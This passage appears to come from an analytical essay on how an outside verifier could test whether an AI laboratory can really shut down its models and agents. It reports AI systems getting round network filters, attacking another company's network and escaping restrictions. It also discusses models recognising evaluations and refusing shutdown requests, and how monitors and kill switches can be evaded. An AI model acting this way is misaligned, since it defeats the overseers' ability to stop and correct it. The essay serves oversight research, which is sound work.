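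OpenAI discovered a fault of this kind during a real incident on 20 September 2026, when a model in training got round the network filters. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. A regular test might have found the fault earlier if the fault already existed and the test resembled the incident.

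Stopping a refinery to test one valve is expensive, so engineers also use partial tests. They close the valve perhaps a tenth of the way and open it again, which shows that it isn't stuck without interrupting the flow. It doesn't show that the valve would close completely. If a monthly partial test finds 60 per cent of hidden failures and a full test each year finds the rest, then with 0.1 failures a year

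P ≈ 0.6 × 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.0225.

That is just over 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the yearly test alone. Nearly all of it comes from failures the partial test can't find.

A laboratory could send the stop command to all 20,000 servers every week in a form that each server acknowledges but does not carry out. This would have exposed the broken connection to the rented site within a week instead of eight months. It would not detect a server that acknowledges the command but fails to end its processes, or reach the 40 servers that nobody had put on the list.

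### The whole system or an isolated part

The protocol takes the example laboratory out of service for three hours, or 0.03 per cent of a year. If each server has eight processors that could each earn $2 an hour, the lost computing is worth about $1 million. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, so at least one laboratory already accepts a much larger continuing overhead for safety.

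Customers may lose more than the laboratory does. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that if a model suddenly becomes unavailable, the work that depends on it could be disrupted overnight. The article adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. A laboratory can tell customers about the 30-day window without revealing the exact time, so they can arrange a substitute, and it can exempt services on which someone's safety depends. Each exemption makes the test less complete, so the verifier should list every exemption in the result.

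Live drills also carry risks. Dropping 200 megawatts of demand within a few minutes could disturb the electricity grid, so the laboratory has to agree with the grid operator how fast to switch off the rows of servers. A training run loses any work since its last checkpoint. Turning off monitoring while capable agents are working would be reckless if nobody else could see them. Only the shift under test should lose monitoring, while a second team in another room keeps watching and can end the exercise.

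Testing on an isolated part of the system avoids most of this. The laboratory could cut 400 servers off from the rest and stop them every week while they run test programs that ignore every request to finish. It could also inject faults there that would be too risky on the full system, and repeat them until the engineers understood the results.

However, a small test can miss problems that appear only at full scale. If the isolated part has 20 agents with 20 credentials each, the issuer clears the queue in 8 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for the whole fleet. The test also misses anything that crosses the boundary, such as an orchestrator that restarts a stopped job at another site. The laboratory might also maintain the isolated part better than the rest. The verifier can reduce this last risk by choosing the rows at random shortly before each test, from those in normal use.

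Feldgoise and colleagues point out that broader interventions may cause more disruption, and this applies to tests as well as emergencies. A reasonable programme would send the harmless command to every server each week, stop a randomly chosen part each month, and shut down everything once a year. If a laboratory has never shut down everything, neither it nor the verifier can know how long that takes.

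### The drills that people have proposed

The public proposals from autumn 2026, most of them from opinion pieces, cover some of these conditions. The opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, which reports no test, defines a stand-down drill as a check that an agent told to stop can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. This definition covers disconnection, credentials and termination. The article also argues that organisations should withhold all system access until their agents have passed the drill as a team. That would make the drill a condition of deployment, which is more than the pending House bill requires.

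Tsipursky's opinion article for broadband operators gives the most concrete procedure. In his drill with the pending supplier notification, the agent works under a credential with a fixed expiry time, and the employee withdraws permission before the credential expires. Any delegated task has to inherit the same limits, and the independent check also covers credentials, delegated tasks and logs. He adds a separate test in which the agent has to summarise a document containing a planted instruction, such as to forward records to a strange address. This test is useful, but it measures whether the agent obeys the wrong people, not whether anyone can stop it. The proposal doesn't specify random timing, time limits or a number of repetitions, so an operator could pass by running it once on a quiet day.

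The op-ed in Eurasia Review, which addresses defence programmes, covers stress and timing in more detail. It calls for contractors to show what happens when an input becomes unreliable, an outside service fails or an operator withdraws permission in the middle of a task. The programme offices overseeing them would measure the time to revoke authority across the full deployment and report the configuration, workload and failure conditions behind each result. The op-ed also warns against averages that hide dangerous delays. If 1,000 jobs stop after an average of 17.5 seconds, and one of them is then delayed to ten minutes, the average rises only to about 18 seconds. The protocol above uses the slowest result for this reason.

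Official guidance is less specific. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills among the October practices. The Vanguard USA says operators should attack their own control measures, using both people and AI systems, before relying on them. MeriTalk reports that a group NIST plans to set up may hold tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an incident. These exercises can reveal that staff don't know whom to call at the cloud company, but they don't test whether a process ends.

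### What laboratories have shown so far

By early December 2026, no laboratory had publicly run a shutdown test under conditions like these. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most AI laboratories have ways to shut their systems down. He left the question of how to verify them to the wider policy debate. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the company runs preparedness exercises in which teams work through different scenarios. These exercises sound like discussions rather than live shutdowns.

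Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June 2026 after a government order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The withdrawal happened under real load, at a time the company had not chosen. But a company can withdraw access without ending any process, and nobody had set time limits or measurements beforehand.

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a performance figure. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that its research jobs need to get output from a model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the sequence. Each job registers and receives an identification number, which it attaches to every request. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, the check fails and the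 job gets no more output.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the last output comes at most 35 seconds after the stop instruction. The delay exists because the system, Control Room, briefly stores permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the model software refuses every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule applied to research on frontier models at launch and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also says it continually checks for models running outside the system.

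This design is sensible, and refusing requests by default deals with one of the faults a verifier would want to inject. But it covers only part of a shutdown. A stopped job's code keeps running, so any scheduled action or open session that doesn't need the model could continue. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI uses other tools to take down the models that serve customers. The 35 seconds exclude the time to notice a problem and decide what to do, and OpenAI's rule allows up to 30 minutes for this after an alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent results under different operating conditions or how often it has used the system to stop a job.

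Control Room would be a good place to start, because a verifier could test the 35-second figure without interrupting a customer or reading any code. The verifier could have OpenAI register 299 harmless jobs across its research machines, each requesting one short answer a second from a model, and order them to stop at random moments over a month. Some orders should come when the machines are busiest, and some when part of the network is down. The published result would be the longest time any job kept receiving answers after being ordered to stop.

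## From a passed test to a real emergency

Suppose the example laboratory adds the two forgotten rows to its list and passes the full protocol in March. In November one of its agents starts breaking into another company's network, and a minister asks whether the laboratory can stop it. The result from March supports a yes only if five premises hold:

1. The system that the verifier tested is the one the laboratory uses.
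2. No copies of it are running anywhere else.
3. The test resembled the emergency.
4. The capability has lasted since March.
5. Someone will notice the problem and give the order in time.

The laboratory needs all five premises to hold, so small doubts about each add up. A verifier that is 90 per cent sure of each premise, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should be only 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, sure of the conclusion. Raising its confidence in one premise to 99 per cent raises its confidence in the conclusion to only 65 per cent.

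### A product that detected its own test

For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests indoors, with the car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers the wheels can turn fast for a long time while nobody steers, which rarely happens on a road. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls properly, and otherwise it weakened them. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

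The readings in the test laboratory were correct, so better instruments there would not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The company confessed only when regulators refused to approve its next models.

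A laboratory can also recognise a shutdown demonstration by signs such as visiting inspectors and an order signed by the verifier. A dishonest laboratory could obey that order in full but use a second procedure for real orders, keeping its most valuable training run going and reporting the machines involved as storage. It has a motive to do so, because a demonstration interrupts work for three hours while a real order might interrupt it for months.

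Random timing and attestation make it hard to swap the machines, but they do not rule out a separate shutdown procedure used only for drills. The closest the verifier can get to a test under real conditions is to measure stops that nobody staged. A laboratory ends jobs every day because of faults, maintenance and alerts. If the verifier leaves its row meters in place and the laboratory keeps publishing top hashes, the verifier can compare these ordinary stops with the demonstration. If jobs end within 35 seconds in drills but take four minutes on other days, the drills are not representative.

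Permanent meters would also be running on the day of a real shutdown order, so the verifier would see within minutes if a training run was still drawing power. But the meters can't make a laboratory obey, and a laboratory that expects to disobey will object to them.

### Copies beyond the laboratory's reach

Even an honest laboratory controls only some of the computers that may hold its model. A cloud company may sell access to the model from its own data centres, and a large customer may run it on its own machines. Someone may have stolen the weights, or the laboratory may have published them. Contracts can bring the cloud company and the customer into the declared system, with their own meters and duty officers. No similar arrangement works for a thief or for everyone who has downloaded a published model.

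A stolen copy of a model needs little equipment to run. Barnett (2026, *The Closing Window*) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A government might order the laboratory to delete a dangerous model permanently. The laboratory can prove that it has erased one particular disk. The verifier fills the disk with random data, which nobody can compress, and then asks the laboratory to return randomly chosen pieces, each within a fraction of a second. If every piece comes back correctly and on time, the disk has no room left for the weights. The time limit keeps the laboratory from storing the random data elsewhere and fetching each piece on request.

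This proves nothing about other disks, and an outsider cannot know how many there were. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on many chips and saves numerous checkpoints. A 60-day run that saves a checkpoint every three hours produces 480. The verifier can watch the laboratory erase all 480 without learning whether somebody copied one during the run.

Encryption helps only partly. If every stored copy were encrypted with the same key, destroying that key would make them all useless at once. But processors have to decrypt the weights to use them, and Barnett warns that someone could then extract them through side channels, physical traces such as variations in power use that reveal what a chip is processing. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett concludes that nobody yet knows how to verify that a model has been deleted,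 even with tamper-proof logs of its whole training.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the paper is mainly about what rival states can prove to each other. An emergency stop is less demanding because it only has to end running processes. Weights on a disk do nothing until somebody loads them, and the example laboratory has to keep its weights because investigators may need them.

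Anyone who does load a stolen copy still needs machines to run it. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. A thief with ten servers would have 0.05 per cent as many as the example laboratory, which has 20,000, so a stop that covered the laboratory and its cloud partners would remove nearly all the capacity to run the model.

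That is somewhat reassuring if harm depends on the number of agents, but a few copies may be enough to break into a network or help build a more dangerous model. Barnett also considers future systems that could obtain computing power and copy themselves without human help. Shutting down a dangerous one after its release could be extraordinarily difficult, and Barnett doubts that even disabling the internet's infrastructure would be certain to work. A demonstration at three sites provides no evidence about any of these cases.

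### Models that recognise a test

The verifier can copy an emergency's load, timing and network faults, but has less control over whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested would therefore have missed most cases.

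Laboratories are unsure how large the problem is. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. The company also worries that models may understand the monitoring around them better than its researchers think. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* says that METR, in its review of Anthropic's earlier sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, named test recognition as its main concern about the assessment of the model's goals.

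OpenAI recently found that six models behaved worse in a test than in real use, contrary to the usual fear that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. On 3 December it published *How we measure alignment* (2026), which draws on a November study by two of its researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how often the models respected warnings in the test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones, yet they respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

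The reason seems to be that models misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they inferred that they should respect warnings, and 22.8 per cent when they thought it was testing their resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that six models is a small sample and that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

A good agent should obey a genuine shutdown request and ignore a forged one, so a model that mistakes a drill for a test of forged orders may refuse a request it would normally obey. Another model may obey only because it has recognised the drill. The verifier cannot correct for test recognition with a safety margin unless it knows whether the drill overstates or understates the model's compliance in a real emergency.

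The error can be large. Suppose a model fails to stop in 0.3 per cent of trials and recognises 80 per cent of the trials as tests. If all the failures came from the other 20 per cent, its failure rate in those trials would be 0.3 / 0.2, or 1.5 per cent. About 15 of the 1,000 agents would then ignore the request in an emergency that none of them took for a test, compared with the three expected from the overall rate.

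This arithmetic does not apply to a forced stop, which does not depend on the model's response. If a model recognizes tests, this therefore weakens the evidence that agents will stop when asked, but it has much less effect on the evidence that engineers can force them to stop.

An agent that suspects a drill may still avoid starting any work elsewhere before the shutdown order, which would leave engineers nothing to clean up. The protocol's planted tasks help because they are present whatever the agents do. Interrupting agents in the middle of real work also helps. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that even a replay of a genuine conversation can look artificial to a model if the simulated replies from its tools are inconsistent. A live drill avoids this problem because it has no simulated replies. The 1,000 test agents could reveal the drill, so the laboratory should keep them running all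 year.

The verifier can make a drill hard to recognise, but can't include a type of failure that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. OpenAI concluded this after limited internal use of a model revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

### What change should void a result

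Between March and November the laboratory will have changed its software hundreds of times. Suppose it makes 50 changes a week to systems on which the shutdown depends, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the shutdown. The chance that the shutdown still works after n weeks without a test or repair is 0.999^(50n), which is 82 per cent after four weeks and 7 per cent after a year.

After each change to its systems, the laboratory should work out which part of the test result the change puts in doubt and repeat only that part. Voiding the whole result after every change would be impractical, because the laboratory would need a new full test within hours. Waiting for the yearly test is no better, because part of the result could remain in doubt for months.

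| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same software around it | Whether agents stop when asked, and whether monitors notice trouble | Compliance and monitoring tests |
| New orchestrator or shutdown software | Whether processes end and stay ended | Forced stops on random rows, before the new version goes to the others |
| New tool, or wider power to delegate | Whether work continues elsewhere | The planted tasks |
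| New outside service that accepts the agents' credentials | Revocation time | The replay test at that service |
| New site or cloud partner | Everything at that site | The full protocol there |

A new model affects the evidence about behaviour more than the evidence about forced stops. Head Topics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説* attributes to OpenAI the view that grounds for trusting one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A circuit breaker works the same way for both generations, but if the new model is better at finding weaknesses in the controls around it, the verifier should also check again that agents cannot reach those controls.

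The verifier can detect changes without reading any code if the laboratory publishes a separate hash for each component that the shutdown uses and chips attest to those hashes. When a hash changes, the verifier can suspend the matching part of the result until the laboratory repeats that test.

Some changes can invalidate a test result without altering any hash. A supplier may start caching the results of its token checks, the cloud company may stop staffing its telephone line at night, or the laboratory may grow. In the protocol, revocation starts at minute 2 and has to finish by minute 10. At 50 cancellations a second, the issuer can cancel 24,000 credentials in those eight minutes, enough for 1,200 agents with 20 each. The result from March therefore lapses once the laboratory runs more than 1,200 agents, even if nobody has changed the software. Both sides should write limits like this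 into the result.

### Whether anyone gives the order in time

In July OpenAI needed four days after the attack on Hugging Face to trace it to its own agents. If checking an alert and ending the processes had each taken another half an hour, the complete response would have taken 97 hours. Ending the processes in 35 seconds instead would have saved less than half an hour. A drill starts when the verifier gives the order, so it leaves out the work of tracing an incident to its source, which has taken longest in practice.

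Once somebody has noticed, cost can hold up the decision. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, H the harm it would prevent and p the chance that the alert is genuine. The order is worth giving when pH is greater than C, or when

p > C / H.

If a full shutdown costs $20 million and would prevent an incident that does $1 billion of damage, it is worth doing once the probability of the incident exceeds 2 per cent. But most of the damage may fall on other people. A laboratory that expects to pay for only a tenth of it has a threshold of 20 per cent, so it will wait for much stronger evidence than the public would want.

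The harm from a shutdown is also likely to grow. Barnett expects societies to become widely dependent on AI, which will make the immediate losses from restraint increasingly visible. IT Brew notes that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should press the button when AI is embedded in business software. If a hospital's staff can no longer schedule operations without the model, the duty officer will hesitate to shut it down, however well the switch works.

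Smaller stops make the decision easier. If the laboratory can halt one row of agents for $20,000, the threshold in the same example falls to 0.002 per cent, and staff can act on almost any alert while they investigate. OpenAI did something similar when it found the unwanted behaviour in its long-running model. It paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

That pause is good evidence of willingness, but OpenAI had little to lose, because the model was in limited internal use and had no paying customers. The new monitor can also pause a session by itself, though the user may then choose to continue. This is reasonable for false alarms, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the work finished. A verifier can examine past decisions like these and the rules for who decides, but it can't create a real conflict between safety and the laboratory's largest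 contract to see what the laboratory would do.

### The switch as a target

A mechanism that can halt 20,000 servers on one order is attractive to attackers. A blackmailer could threaten to use it, and a rival state could set it off in a crisis. The shutdown software also runs on every server and can end any process, so an intruder who altered it might control the whole fleet. Even a mistake in such software can do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

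An agent might also interfere with the switch. IT Brew raises this possibility because agents have already escaped their restrictions to finish a task. Keeping the switch on hardware and accounts that agents cannot reach addresses this risk and also makes it harder for human intruders to get in.

Requiring several people to approve an order protects against forgery but makes a genuine order harder to give. Suppose five officers can approve a shutdown. Each is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting any one officer's approval key.

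| Approvals needed | Chance that the attacker can order a shutdown | Chance that the staff cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the officers' keys and absences are independent. One convincing message could deceive several officers, and all of them may be away at the same conference.

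The number of approvals required should depend on which error is worse. A false shutdown interrupts service for some hours, but the laboratory can restart the servers, whereas a missed shutdown may allow irreversible harm. This favours requiring few approvals to stop the servers and more to restart them, unless the model supports services on which lives depend. The laboratory can limit the damage further by building the shutdown software so that it accepts only an order to stop and cannot install or run anything else.

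Demonstrations add a smaller risk. A report that the rented site was slowest and that its staff took 12 minutes to answer the telephone would help an attacker. The verifier can publish that the laboratory failed but withhold the location until engineers have repaired the fault.

### Whether a partial capability is worth having

Some practitioners think a universal off switch is too ambitious. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that it is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that each organisation control its own agents and defend itself against everyone else's. Others in the same article suggest dividing agents into small groups with separate identities, or giving them credentials that expire so that no agent runs indefinitely.

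Rebholz is right about a switch for all the world's agents. His objection is weaker against a laboratory that promises to stop only its own declared system, which is close to the local control he recommends. It does apply to any law that relies on a laboratory's switch reaching beyond that system. Besides the House bill, a Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", and lawmakers could easily assume that such a button would stop every copy of a model.

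Paul Christiano has a deeper objection. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, which he and Wiblin have published. His second lecture covers why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, later led safety work at the US government's AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast as they can, and acknowledges that any such number is subjective opinion.

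The reasons he gave that month mostly concern the circumstances of a shutdown. In an interview quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he argued that if a laboratory built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there would be a good chance that the system would leak or be stolen. He also doubted that present risk assessment could detect trouble early enough for anyone to respond. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports that giving up AI is risky for a country or company while others keep using it, and that people will soon have to rely on AI to review other AI because they will no longer be able to follow much of its development. If so, a full shutdown would also turn off some of the systems that staff use to understand what went wrong.

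Better drills would do little to answer Christiano's case, which is mainly about copies, detection and the losses from stopping. Forcing a system to stop faster does not recover stolen weights. His forecasts of much more capable systems within a year or two are contested, and the case for a switch looks stronger if he is wrong about the timing.

The incidents so far are a reason to have even a limited switch. In July, OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's machines when they attacked Hugging Face, and the AI Security Institute's agents were in its own test systems. In September, OpenAI's automatic stop failed, but engineers could still end the run by hand. In each case, once somebody knew about the problem, a tested ability to stop the declared system would have been enough, without recalling stolen weights or switching off the internet.

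A passed test could encourage a laboratory to run agents that it would otherwise have kept contained. Barnett and Christiano would both worry that the switch would then fail against the systems people most want it for. But Christiano's own proposal is to slow down now, until laboratories have the security and governance to hit the brakes later, and that also depends on laboratories being able to stop the machines they control.
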